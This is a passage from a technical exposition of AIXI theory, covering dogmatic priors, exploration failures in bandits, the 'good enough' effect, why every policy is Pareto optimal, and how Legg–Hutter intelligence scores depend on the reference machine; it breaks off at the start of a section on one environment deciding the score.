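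If the agent deviates from π even once, ν gives reward 0 whatever it does afterwards, so ν no longer favours one action over another. All differences in value then come from ξ, and from then on the agent acts as AIXI on the old machine would after the same history. If the next percept is anything other than observation 0 and reward 0, the agent also learns that ν was wrong. The same would happen if someone took over the agent's controls and made it deviate once. Left to itself, the agent has no reason to deviate as long as the value it expects from following π stays high enough.

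### Copying a policy in every environment

The theorem leaves open how long the agent obeys, since this depends on what ξ comes to expect. For an agent that discounts the future, however, obedience for a limited time is enough to settle nearly all of its value. Leike and Hutter use this to prove a corollary without any condition on the history. For every computable policy π and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a universal mixture ξ′ such that AIXI with ξ′ satisfies

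|V(AIXI, μ) − V(π, μ)| < ε

in every environment μ, where both values are taken at the start. This includes environments that no program can compute.

To prove this, we first choose k large enough that everything after step k can change the value by less than ε. For the earlier agent with γ = 0.9, k = 44 is enough if ε = 0.01. We then choose a threshold ε′ < ε for the dogmatic prior, small enough that the agent follows π for all k steps whatever it experiences. Such a positive ε′ exists because the set of possible percepts is finite, so there are only finitely many histories of at most k steps, and π's expected value under ξ is positive after each of them.

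We can estimate how small ε′ has to be. Suppose there are only two possible percepts, reward 0 and reward 1. Before its 44th action, the agent has seen 43 percepts. For every string of 43 percepts, there is a program of 43 + c bits that prints the string and then gives reward 1 forever, where c is the same for every string. Whatever the agent has seen, one of these programs predicted it perfectly, so that program's weight is still at least 2^(−43−c). In that program's environment, π now has value 1. Hence the value of π under ξ is always at least 2^(−43−c), and any smaller ε′ is enough for all 44 steps.

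AIXI copies π even in an environment where π never earns any reward. The agent stops copying π when it expects too little reward, but with such a small ε′, 43 zeros in a row do not lower its expectations far enough. It may well stop later, but by then discounting has made the remaining rewards almost worthless.

The corollary is stated for computable policies, but this restriction is unnecessary for values at the start. Leike and Hutter note, in a different proof, that one can store the first k actions of any policy in a lookup table and choose some fixed action afterwards. The table is finite, so the resulting policy is computable even if the original is not. A dogmatic prior for the new policy then makes AIXI follow the original one for k steps, and its value differs from the original's by less than ε. For example, AIXI on one machine can copy the incomputable choices of AIXI on another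 this way.

The corollary applies to good policies as well as bad ones. If a computable policy does very well in some environment, there is a machine on which AIXI does almost as well there. A designer who knew which actions were dangerous could choose a π that avoids them, and the threat of hell would then keep AIXI from taking them.

The approximation becomes exact for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. For any policy π, computable or not, some universal mixture makes π(h) the only optimal action after every history h of fewer than m steps that is consistent with π. The proof is the same as before, except that nothing remains after step m to cause a difference.

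An agent that lives for three steps might have two possible actions and two possible percepts. Under any fixed policy, it can face one history before the first action, two before the second and four before the third. A lookup table with seven entries therefore specifies its behaviour, and there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to fill it in. For each of these 128 behaviours, there is a universal machine on which it is the only optimal one. With the indifference prior, a single machine makes all 128 optimal.

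### Why there is no invariance theorem for AIXI

By the invariance theorem, changing the universal machine can worsen predictions by at most a fixed number of bits. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no theorem of this kind. Their corollary rules out the simplest version, a limit on the difference between AIXI's values on two machines. In an environment that gives reward 1 for action 0 and reward 0 for action 1, AIXI's value can be as close to 1 as one likes on a machine with a dogmatic prior for "always 0", and as close to 0 as one likes on a machine with a dogmatic prior for "always 1". So no limit below 1, the largest possible difference, holds for all pairs of universal machines.

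The dogmatic prior also rules out a limit that depends on the two machines, like the limit in prediction. With such a limit, AIXI on a poor machine would lose a certain total amount of reward, fixed by the compiler length, and then catch up.

Suppose an environment μ always gives a reward of 0.3 for action 0 and 1 for action 1, and has weight 1/1,024 on an ordinary machine U. Let one machine be dogmatic about "always 0" and another about "always 1", both with ε = 2^(−12), or about 0.00024. Each action in μ determines its reward, so percepts from μ never lower μ's weight under ξ, which stays at least 1/1,024. The expected reward from "always 0" under ξ is therefore always at least 0.3/1,024, or about 0.00029, which is above ε. The same reasoning gives an even higher expected reward for "always 1".

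Both agents always follow their policies. The first receives a reward of 0.3 at every step and the second receives 1, so after a thousand steps the first is 700 behind, and the gap keeps growing. Yet both machines can run any program for U with a 13-bit header. For a predictor, such a header would add at most 13 to the limit on its mistakes.

The two mixtures differ from ξ only by constant factors, just as they would in prediction. A predictor sees at every step whether its forecast was right, so a forecast distorted by a bad machine soon loses some weight. The two agents here, however, disagree only about what would follow actions that at least one of them never takes. The first agent's prior contains a false forecast about action 1, but the agent never takes that action, so no percept ever tests the forecast.

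An invariance theorem has to hold for every universal machine, so one pair of machines like this refutes it. A narrower theorem might still hold for a restricted set of machines, but the restriction would have to exclude machines like these two, which universality alone does not do.

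## Why does experience not correct AIXI, and in which tasks does it?

With experience, AIXI's estimate of the reward its own policy will bring converges to the true value on every universal machine, even a dogmatic one. But AIXI chooses an action by comparing it with the alternatives, and experience need not correct its estimates for actions it never takes. In some tasks it learns about the alternatives anyway, but in others it never does, and for every universal machine there is an environment in which AIXI stops exploring too soon.

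### What the agent learns about its own policy

Researchers call learning "on-policy" if it concerns the policy the agent is following, and "off-policy" if it concerns some other policy. AIXI has a strong guarantee of on-policy learning. Suppose the true environment μ belongs to AIXI's class, and a policy π interacts with μ and so produces an ever longer history h. Then, with probability 1,

V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, μ | h) → 0.

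Hutter proved a somewhat weaker version in his 2005 book, and Leike proves this one.

Since ξ contains μ with some weight w(μ) > 0, it gives every event at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. A general theorem on merging predictions then implies that the largest difference between the probabilities ξ and μ give to any event in the rest of the agent's life shrinks to 0. A value is the expectation of a number between 0 and 1, so the values under ξ and μ cannot differ by more than this difference.

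The argument needs only a positive w(μ), however small, so it also holds for a dogmatic prior. It doesn't say how long convergence takes.

Nor does it imply that π is any good, because it guarantees nothing about the agent's estimates for other policies.

### A better arm that the agent never pulls

The simplest task in which this can happen is a multi-armed bandit, where the agent makes no observations and the probability of each reward depends only on which arm it has just pulled. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.1, arm B always gives 0.9, and AIXI has a dogmatic prior for the policy "always pull A", with ε = 0.05.

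After many pulls of A, the agent correctly expects a reward of 0.1 from it. By the proof in the previous section, its estimate for B is at most 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048, although the true value is 0.9. So it pulls A and gets 0.8 less per step than it would from B. Its rewards match its forecasts, so comparing the two would not reveal the mistake.

The theorem about the dogmatic prior guarantees this lock-in only while the value of "always pull A" under ξ is above 0.05. On-policy convergence eventually ensures this by bringing the estimate close to 0.1, but the estimate may still be lower in the first few steps. If ξ initially assigns a value of only 0.03 to A and 0.9 to B, then trying B is worth about 0.043 under the dogmatic prior, so the agent tries it. The reward of 0.9 then shows the agent that pulling B does not lead to hell.

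A designer can remove this dependence on early expectations by choosing a smaller ε, as in the earlier example with rewards of 0.3 and 1. If this bandit has weight 1/1,024 in ξ, ε = 0.00009 is small enough to keep the agent on A from the first step.

The task is easy. Leike points out that an agent can get close to optimal in the long run by pulling the arm with the best average so far, except that at step t it pulls a random arm with probability 1/t. That averages only about 14 random pulls over the first million steps, and the dogmatic agent would need just one pull of B.

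### Worse than guessing

Leike and Hutter ask whether AIXI at least succeeds in every task of some simpler kind, such as predicting sequences or playing bandits. Without further assumptions about the universal machine, they cannot guarantee this for any kind they consider. In each case, they choose a poor computable policy whose rewards stay bounded away from zero and give AIXI a dogmatic prior for it.

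In sequence prediction, the agent guesses the next bit and gets reward 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. A policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong earns an average reward of 1/3, while random guessing earns 1/2. If the sequence is all 1s, for example, this policy guesses 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, its value in this environment stays between 0.30 and 0.37, depending on how soon the next correct guess is due. With a small enough ε, AIXI follows this policy forever.

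Such an agent may predict correctly which of its guesses will earn nothing. It makes them anyway because it expects a correct guess in the wrong place to lead to hell. Solomonoff's predictor cannot keep making such guesses, because it doesn't weigh their consequences.

The same can happen in a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where the next percept depends only on the latest observation, called the state, and the latest action. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI going round any loop of states that brings some expected reward. For example, a robot that gets a little reward for walking back and forth between two rooms might never open the door to a third. The argument also holds when part of the state is hidden from the agent. In a bandit, the agent can get stuck on any arm that gives some reward on average.

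### Looking only one step ahead

AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it considers only the next reward at every step. Leike and Hutter cite Hutter's book for this result and comment that no threat of hell can deter an agent this hedonistic.

That explanation is incomplete, because the hell in the dogmatic prior starts immediately, so an agent that considers only the next reward still expects a reward of 0 if it disobeys. But a wrong guess also earns 0. Once the agent has learned that obeying the dogma would make its next guess wrong, it expects to lose no reward by guessing the other bit.

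If a program generates the sequence, the agent makes at most 1/w₀ − 1 mistakes, where w₀ is the initial weight of the true environment in the agent's mixture. Let w be the current weight of that environment. Whenever the agent guesses wrong, the other bit would have earned reward 1, so the agent's expected reward for that bit was at least w. It preferred the wrong bit, so it expected at least w from that one too. It therefore gave the actual outcome, a reward of 0, a probability of at most 1 − w. Updating on this outcome raises the weight of the true environment to at least w/(1 − w), so 1/w falls by at least 1. Correct guesses never lower w, and 1/w starts at 1/w₀ and cannot go below 1, so the bound follows.

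For a weight of 1/1,024, the short-sighted agent makes at most 1,023 mistakes, while a Solomonoff predictor with a 10-bit program for the same sequence makes at most 10. If a different machine adds a 13-bit header, the predictor's limit rises to 23 and the agent's to about 8.4 million. A bad choice of machine can therefore delay the short-sighted agent for a very long time, but not forever.

The same short horizon doesn't help with the bandit above. Pulling A earns 0.1 immediately, while the dogmatic agent expects at most 0.048 from B, so it keeps pulling A even if it considers only the next reward.

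### When no mistake is permanent

Looking far ahead can also help, provided the agent considers only environments in which it can recover from its mistakes. A Markov decision process is ergodic if the agent gets from any state to any other in a finite expected number of steps, whatever policy it follows, so it has no traps. Hutter's book contains a theorem about Bayesian agents that consider only ergodic Markov decision processes and whose effective horizon grows without limit. The value of the Bayes-optimal policy then converges to the best achievable value, for any prior that gives positive weight to every environment the agent considers.

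The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry nearly all of the remaining discount weight. For the agent with γ = 0.9, 99 per cent of that weight lies in the next 44 steps, whatever the agent's age. If the weight of step t is instead 1/t², the horizon grows with age, because 99 per cent of the remaining weight is spread over roughly the next 99t steps. At step 100 the agent looks about 10,000 steps ahead, and at step 1,000 about 100,000.

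For example, a two-armed bandit is trivially ergodic because it has only one state. Suppose the agent knows that arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.01 to its giving 1. A single pull of B would show which reward it gives.

With γ = 0.9, the next step carries a tenth of the total weight. Pulling B once and then staying with whichever arm is better is worth

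0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 0.4555,

which is less than the 0.5 from always pulling A. So the agent pulls A. This tells it nothing about B, and since its horizon never changes, it faces exactly the same comparison at every later step. If B actually pays 1, the agent loses 0.5 per step forever. It would try B only if it gave the better possibility a probability above 1/11, or about 0.09.

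With weights of 1/t², testing B still loses half a unit of reward, but the benefit of finding a better arm extends over a longer future as t grows. This agent tries B at about step 200. It will eventually consider one pull worthwhile, however small the probability it gives to B being better.

Patience would not have helped in the earlier choice between heaven and hell. An agent that chooses wrongly there loses all later reward, so a longer horizon increases the possible loss as much as the possible gain.

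Hutter's theorem assumes that the agent's designer has already ruled out environments with permanent punishment. AIXI's class contains such traps, and AIXI cannot rule them out in advance, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, even if the environment it faces is ergodic. A growing horizon doesn't help either, because the proof of the dogmatic prior works for every way of discounting.

### Learning from someone else's history

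Hutter's original self-optimising theorem, mentioned in the first section, seems to give a stronger guarantee. Leike calls it "a source of great confusion", because Hutter's book doesn't state clearly how the histories in it arise. Leike's version specifies that some policy π produces the history by interacting with the true environment μ. Suppose there is a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, … such that, in every environment of the class, the value of πₜ after the first t steps of this history approaches the best achievable value. Then, along the same history, the value of the Bayes-optimal policy in μ also approaches the best achievable value.

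But π produced that history, and π may explore far more than the Bayes-optimal policy would. The theorem is about a Bayesian agent that takes over from a good explorer. In the last bandit, the agent with γ = 0.9 would choose correctly if it started with a history containing even one pull of B, but it never pulls B itself. To conclude from the theorem that the agent succeeds on its own, we must also show that the Bayes-optimal policy itself produces histories that meet the condition.

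Leike and Hutter note that the original theorem doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, because no policy is self-optimising there. If rewards count from the first step, two environments are enough to show this. In one, starting with action 0 leads to heaven and starting with action 1 leads to hell. In the other, the outcomes are reversed, so every policy ends up in hell in one of the two.

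### The "good enough" effect

One could object that this standard is too strict and that an agent should only have to make the best of its current situation. Asymptotic optality is a standard of this kind. A policy meets it if, in every environment of the class, its value along its own history approaches the best value achievable from that point on, so past losses don't count against it. Even an agent in hell meets the standard there, because no action would bring any reward.

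Hutter conjectured that AIXI would be at least weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its shortfall from the optimal policy goes to 0 on average over time. Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI can remain suboptimal, and extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to any prior fixed in advance. Leike restates a theorem from *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (Orseau, 2013) that no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal if the class of environments includes all computable ones. This holds for every universal prior, so no choice of universal machine can avoid it.

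The proof uses an environment μ with two actions, α and β. In the starting state, β gives a reward of 1/2 and leaves the agent there, while α sends it on a detour without reward. If the agent leaves at step t, the detour lasts until the steps after it carry at most 1/t of the discount weight that remained at step t, so later detours are longer. With γ = 0.9, a detour that starts at step 100 lasts 44 steps, one at step 1,000 lasts 66, and one at step 1,000,000 lasts 132.

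Suppose the agent took α infinitely often. Each time it did so, at some step t, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/t. By on-policy convergence, the agent's estimate of that value would get close to the true value, so its estimates at these steps would approach zero as t grows.

The agent can always take β forever, which is worth 1/2 in μ. Since μ is deterministic, its weight never falls below its prior weight w(μ) as long as the agent is in μ. The agent therefore always expects at least w(μ)/2 from taking β forever. If w(μ) is 1/1,024, that is 1/2,048. This lower bound stays fixed, while the agent's estimate for the detour goes to 0. So after some step t₀, the agent always estimates that α is worse than β and never takes α again.

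The agent is right to choose β in μ, where β is the better action. It fails in another environment, which is the same as μ up to step t₀ but gives reward 1 for α at every step from then on. The agent sees the same percepts as in μ because it no longer takes the action whose reward has changed, so it keeps receiving 1/2 forever when it could receive 1. The changed environment is computable because its program can include t₀ as a constant.

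Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough and that more exploration isn't worthwhile. On-policy convergence contributes to this, because it leads the agent to conclude, correctly, that detours don't increase its reward.

How serious this fault is remains debatable. The agent could not have learned from any evidence before step t₀ that α would change. To meet the standard, it would have to keep checking forever, even in environments where nothing changes and each check forfeits nearly all its discounted future reward. Leike also cites a proof by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, Bayesian or not, converges to the best value in every computable environment. Still, with geometric discounting, some other agents meet the weak form of the standard. AIXI fails even that, because its gap stays at 1/2 and so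 the average gap does not approach zero.

A dogmatic prior does more damage than the good enough effect. Orseau's agent may explore for a very long time, and by the time it stops, it has evidence that exploring isn't worthwhile. It fails only if the environment changes after that. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI may never explore at all, and it can miss out on reward even in an environment as stable as a two-armed bandit. But this requires a badly chosen universal machine, whereas the good enough effect occurs on all of them.

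### A grid without traps

The program AIXIjs lets users watch a Bayesian agent get stuck in this way. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis supervised by Leike and Hutter, describes the program, which is a collection of demonstrations that run in a web browser. Most of them put an agent in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. One square contains a dispenser, which gives the agent a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step it spends there. Moving to another square reduces the agent's reward by 1.

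In the demonstration of a dogmatic prior, the agent starts in a corner and believes with 99 per cent probability that the squares next to it are traps. A trap would give it a penalty of 5 at every step forever, while waiting in the corner gives a penalty of only 1 per step. The grid actually has no traps, but the agent stays in the corner for the whole simulation and never receives a positive reward.

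Even if a safe square led straight to a dispenser, which gives an average reward of 75 per step, the 1 per cent chance of safety would add only 0.75 per step to the agent's expected reward. The 99 per cent chance of a trap would subtract 4.95. At best, the agent would therefore expect to lose about 4.2 per step by moving, compared with 1 by staying put, so it stays. Moving could be worthwhile only if the agent put the probability of a trap below 95 per cent, but it can learn whether there is a trap only by moving.

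Aslanides reports no measurements for this demonstration and leaves out the reward plot because it would be "very boring", so the demonstration is best seen as an illustration of the argument. In his ordinary experiments, an agent of the same type starts with equal weights on all possible locations of the dispenser and walks around looking for it. Its rewards vary widely over 50 runs because it sometimes finds the dispenser early, sometimes late and sometimes not at all.

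The agent in the corner is also much simpler than AIXI. It considers a limited set of grids instead of all computable environments, and it estimates values by simulating random futures a few steps ahead. Aslanides wrote its prior by hand instead of deriving it from a universal machine. The demonstration therefore cannot show how likely a universal machine is to produce such a prior, but it shows that a Bayesian agent can get stuck even when it considers only a small class of environments.

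## Does Pareto optimality rule out any behaviour?

An AIXI whose dogmatic prior makes it pull the worse arm of a bandit forever is still Pareto optimal, which is one of the optimality properties Hutter proved for AIXI. Pareto optimality doesn't rule out any behaviour, because every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's class of environments, including one that never does anything.

### Hutter's theorem

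Let M be a class of environments. A policy π̃ dominates π in M if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one:

V(π̃, ν) ≥ V(π, ν) for every ν in M, and V(π̃, ρ) > V(π, ρ) for at least one ρ in M,

where V is the value at the start. A policy is Pareto optimal in M if no policy dominates it. The term comes from economics, where an allocation of goods is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing. Here environments take the place of people.

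Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Suppose some policy π̃ dominates AIXI, meaning that its value is at least as high as AIXI's in every environment and strictly higher in some environment ρ. A policy's value in the universal mixture ξ is the weighted average of its values in all the environments, and ρ has positive weight, so π̃ has a higher value in ξ than AIXI does. But AIXI has the highest value in ξ by definition, so no such π̃ exists.

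Pareto optimality looked like good support for AIXI because it doesn't require deciding how much each environment counts. AIXI will usually do worse in a given environment than a policy tailored to that environment, and the tailored policy will probably do worse elsewhere, so which is better overall depends on how the environments are weighted. A policy that did better than AIXI in some environment and worse in none would be better under any weighting, and the theorem shows that no such policy exists. The theorem also holds for every class of environments. Hutter called Pareto optimality a "natural demand" on an optimal policy, although he presented it as a necessary condition, not a sufficient one.

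Some later accounts cite the result in AIXI's favour. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes AIXI as optimal because no other agent performs better in all possible environments. Read literally, that is true of every policy, because in heaven every policy has value 1 and none can do better. Hutter's definition allows ties, so it takes more work to show that every policy meets it too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's "nice optimality results", but warns that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, counts it among the criteria that are "too weak to be useful".

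### Why every policy passes

Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all of AIXI's environments. Suppose instead that some policy π̃ dominates a policy π. Then π̃ has a higher value than π in some environment ρ, so the two must choose different actions somewhere. Leike and Hutter take the shortest history h′ that is consistent with both policies and after which the policies choose different actions and π̃ has the higher value in ρ. If several are equally short, they take the first in alphabetical order. Let k be the step after h′. Since the values differ after h′, some reward at step k or later must still count, so Γₖ > 0. This excludes policies that differ only after the agent's lifetime has ended.

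Now define an environment μ as follows:

- For the first k − 1 steps, μ returns the percepts recorded in h′, whatever the agent does.
- If the agent's action at step k is π(h′), μ gives reward 1 forever.
- If the agent takes any other action at step k, μ gives reward 0 forever.

Both policies respond to the recorded percepts with the actions in h′, so both arrive at step k with this history and the same rewards. Then π goes to heaven and π̃ goes to hell. The difference in value is

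V(π, μ) − V(π̃, μ) = Γₖ/Γ₁ > 0.

So π̃ does worse than π in μ and doesn't dominate it after all.

Leike and Hutter call μ a "buddy environment" of π. A single buddy only stops a policy from dominating π if that policy first differs from π after one particular history, but π has a buddy for every history it can face. With two possible percepts, π can face 2^(k−1) histories before step k, so it has that many buddies for that step.

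The proof needs μ to be computable, and μ is computable even if π isn't. Suppose π takes action 1 at step t if the t-th program on some list halts, and action 0 if it doesn't. No program computes this policy. But to block a rival that first differs from π at step 5, μ only has to store four percepts and the action π takes at step 5, which is a single bit. That bit is either 0 or 1, so one of two programs computes μ, and the proof doesn't require us to know which.

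### A policy that does nothing

Suppose the agent can do nothing (action 0) or press a button (action 1), and let π be the policy of always doing nothing. A more sensible policy does nothing for two steps. If both rewards were 0, it presses the button at every later step, and otherwise it keeps doing nothing.

In an environment that gives reward 1 for each press and 0 otherwise, the rival misses the first two rewards and gets all the rest. With γ = 0.9, the rival has value 0.81 and π has value 0. In the buddy environment, the first two rewards are 0, and every later reward is 1 if the third action is 0, or 0 if the third action is 1. There π has value 0.81 and the rival has value 0, so neither policy dominates the other.

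The two differences are equal in size because both are as large as possible. The rival copies π for two steps, so by the earlier lemma on discounting, their values can differ by at most 0.81 in any environment. The rival loses that full amount in the buddy environment, which is at least as much as it could gain in any other. One can still prefer the rival because the buddy environment is far-fetched, but that means giving that environment less weight, and Pareto optimality was attractive because it required no weights. Hutter's stricter criterion, balanced Pareto optimality, uses the prior's weights and so depends on the universal machine.

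By the same argument, the policy of typing "I am stupid" at every step is Pareto optimal, and so is a policy that minimises expected reward under AIXI's own prior.

### Policies that use chance

Leike extends the theorem to policies that choose their actions at random with given probabilities. If a rival differs from such a policy π after some history h′, then π takes some action α there with higher probability than the rival does. The buddy environment rewards α. For example, suppose π tosses a fair coin at the first step and the rival takes action 1 with probability 0.4. An environment that sends the agent to heaven after action 1 and to hell after action 0 gives π a value of 0.5 and the rival 0.4.

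The construction needs a small repair for later steps. In Leike's proof, as in the original one, the buddy environment ignores the agent's actions before step k. A randomised policy may therefore reach step k through a different history, in which the rival takes α more often. Suppose both policies toss a fair coin to choose the first action. After action 0, π takes α with probability 0.6 and the rival with probability 0.5, but after action 1, π never takes α and the rival always does. An environment that rewards α after either first action sends π to heaven with probability 0.3 and the rival with probability 0.75. If the environment instead gives reward 0 from then on whenever the first action isn't 0, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.25, so π has the higher probability, as the proof requires.

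Leike's version also requires only that the class contain the computable environments that never stop producing percepts, so excluding the programs that do stop would still leave every policy Pareto optimal.

### The universal machine plays no part

Unlike the results about the indifference and dogmatic priors, this theorem does not depend on the choice of universal machine, because the definition of Pareto optimality contains no prior. The definition compares the values of policies in individual environments, and these values depend only on the policy, the environment and the discounting. Changing the machine changes which policies count as AIXI, but every policy, including doing nothing, would remain Pareto optimal even if someone found a perfectly natural machine.

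For an agent with a finite lifetime, a bad prior gives a shorter proof that every policy is Pareto optimal. Under the indifference prior, every policy has the highest possible value in the same universal mixture. Hutter's proof shows that any policy with the highest value in a mixture with positive weights is Pareto optimal, so it applies to every policy here. This argument uses a bad universal machine, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that machine.

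### Classes in which a policy can fail

Pareto optimality does rule out some policies if the class of environments is small enough. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) proves that, for a suitable pair of environments with a fixed number of steps, a Pareto optimal policy must maximise some weighted average of its values in the two. Suppose an agent acts once, and action 0 gives a reward of 0.8 in one environment and 0.4 in the other, while action 1 gives 0.3 and 0.2. Action 0 has the higher average under every weighting, so a policy that chooses action 1 is not Pareto optimal. The same policy becomes Pareto optimal if the class also includes a third environment in which action 1 gives a higher reward than action 0.

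Pareto optimality can still rule out a policy when the class of environments is somewhat larger. Take the 121 two-armed bandits in which each arm pays a fixed reward of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The policy "always pull A" is not Pareto optimal in this class. A rival that pulls A once and switches to B if A paid nothing does equally well in the 110 bandits where A pays something. In the other 11, it does better unless B also pays nothing. The rival no longer dominates "always pull A" in the class of all computable environments, because that class includes a buddy in which arm A pays 0 the first time and 1 forever after if the agent stays with it, while switching leads to hell. The smaller class leaves this environment out because it isn't a bandit.

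Pareto optimality is a weak standard even among these bandits. The rival policy is Pareto optimal, because pulling B after A has given some reward would lose reward in a bandit where B gives none. But if A gives a reward of 0.1 per pull and B gives 0.9, the rival policy keeps pulling A forever.

If each arm gives a reward with a fixed probability instead, "always pull A" becomes Pareto optimal again, since it is the best policy whenever A is the better arm. But a policy that switches arms after a reward and stays after a failure may not be Pareto optimal. Suppose an agent following this policy has two pulls and picks the first arm by tossing a coin. If one arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, the agent's second pull is rewarded with probability 0.18. Choosing the second arm by another coin toss would raise this to 0.5. The second coin toss is better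 whenever the arms' probabilities differ and equally good when they don't, so it dominates switching after a reward. It no longer dominates in a richer class that includes environments where switching is better, such as picking berries from bushes that are empty once picked.

In all these classes, past percepts limit what an action can lead to next. Restricting how much computation an environment may use doesn't achieve this. Leike and Hutter remark that a buddy environment is a partially observable Markov decision process with finitely many states, where "partially observable" means that the agent can't always tell from the latest percept which state it is in. The buddy environment for the do-nothing policy above has only five states: three positions in the script, heaven and hell. So every policy is also Pareto optimal in the class of all such processes, which is far smaller than AIXI's.

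Excluding permanent heavens and hells isn't enough either. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that researchers typically assume environments are ergodic. But a buddy environment doesn't need traps. Suppose the action π takes at step k leads to eight steps of reward 1 with probability 0.9, and otherwise to eight steps of reward 0. Any other action leads to the eight rewarded steps with probability only 0.1. In both cases the environment then starts again from the beginning, so every policy keeps returning to every state. With γ = 0.9, the eight steps carry about 57 per cent of the discount weight that remains at step k, which gives π an expected lead of 0.8 × 0.57, or about 0.46 of that weight. Later steps carry only 0.43 of it, so a policy that takes a different action at step k can't catch up.

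## How far can the choice of machine move a policy's intelligence score?

Every policy is Pareto optimal because Pareto optimality doesn't weight the environments. Legg–Hutter intelligence, written Υ, is a policy's average value over all environments, weighted by a universal prior, so it usually ranks some policies above others. But the weights depend on the universal machine, and a suitable machine can bring any policy's score arbitrarily close to any number from 0 to 1.

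### An average over all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit people, animals and machines alike. They condensed many informal definitions into one phrase: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. Rewards represent the goals, and the sum represents the wide range. The weights favour simple environments, so an agent that follows Occam's razor does well on average. Legg and Hutter point out that ordinary intelligence tests reward the same habit. A test that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 expects the answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it continues with 58, and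 nobody gets a mark for that.

A narrow specialist gets a low score. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, played chess extremely well but could do nothing in other environments. If the shortest program for chess were 500 bits long, a perfect chess record would add at most 2^(−500) to Deep Blue's score. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, because that learner can exploit regularities in many simple environments.

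They saw that the choice of reference machine was a problem. Changing the machine alters the weights by at most a constant factor, which they considered "some protection", but they acknowledged that it can change which of two agents scores higher. They suggested admitting only machines with few states and symbols, and expected the choice among these simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They conceded that nobody had found an elegant solution. They nevertheless listed objectivity among the measure's virtues, and Hutter still called the measure "objective" in 2009.

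### Why AIXI comes first

Leike and Hutter adapt the measure to discounted rewards and to AIXI's full class of environments. They also make the universal mixture ξ explicit, because they compare scores on different machines:

Υ(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ),

with all values taken at the start of the history. The second equality is the fact on which Hutter's proof of Pareto optimality relied: a policy's value in ξ is the weighted average of its values in the environments. AIXI maximises that value, so it has the highest score on its own machine.

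Balanced Pareto optimality, Hutter's stricter version of Pareto optimality, turns out to be the same thing. A policy π has this property if, for every rival π̃,

Σ w(ν) · [V(π, ν) − V(π̃, ν)] ≥ 0.

The left-hand side equals Υ(π, ξ) − Υ(π̃, ξ), so Leike concludes that the balanced Pareto optimal policies are exactly those with the highest intelligence.

Having the top score is slightly different from being AIXI. AIXI must choose a best action after every history, including histories that its own earlier actions rule out. The score doesn't count those histories, so if a policy goes left at the first step, its score doesn't depend on what it would have done after going right.

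Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence in its favour. AIXI's score on a machine other than its own is more informative.

### The range of scores on one machine

No policy scores exactly 0 or exactly 1. Every policy collects full reward in heaven and none in hell. Both environments are computable, so both have positive weight. If each has weight 0.001, all scores lie between 0.001 and 0.999.

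A policy that minimises expected reward under ξ gets the lowest score. Leike and Hutter call this policy AIXI's "twin sister". They remark that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, since replacing each reward r with 1 − r would turn a reward minimiser into a maximiser.

A computable policy can come arbitrarily close to the score of any policy, because a lookup table can copy that policy for as many steps as discounting requires. For the 44 steps that mattered to the earlier agent with γ = 0.9, the table is finite but needs about 18 trillion entries if there are two possible percepts. Leike and Hutter add that no computable policy reaches the top score exactly, because AIXI is incomputable. This requires an infinite lifetime, because if rewards stop counting after m steps, a table for m steps matches AIXI's score exactly.

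The attainable scores may leave a wide gap. Let ν be an environment in which the first action α leads to heaven and the first action β leads to hell, and measure intelligence with the mixture

ξ′ = 0.999·ν + 0.001·ξ.

A policy that starts with α scores more than 0.999, and one that starts with β scores less than 0.001. No deterministic policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999.

Randomised policies achieve the scores in between. A policy that starts with α with probability 0.4 scores about 0.4 here. More generally, Leike reaches any score between the lowest and the highest by following AIXI with some probability p and the reward minimiser otherwise. The agent must make this choice once and stick to it, but a policy in this theory is only a rule that turns histories into action probabilities, so it has no private memory to store the result of a coin toss.

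*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) shows how to write such a policy anyway. After each history, the policy weights every candidate policy by its initial probability times the probability that it would have taken the actions so far, then uses these weights to average their probabilities for the next action. An equal mixture of "always 0" and "always 1" thus tosses a coin at the first step and repeats that action forever. If an environment leads to heaven only if the first ten actions are identical, this policy always gets there, whereas an agent that tosses a new coin at each step has a 1 in 512 chance. The paper proves that a mixture's score is the average of its members' scores, weighted by their initial probabilities. Randomising can therefore reach scores between those of the members, but never a score above the best of them.

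### One environment can decide the score

Take any environment μ and give it nearly all the weight:

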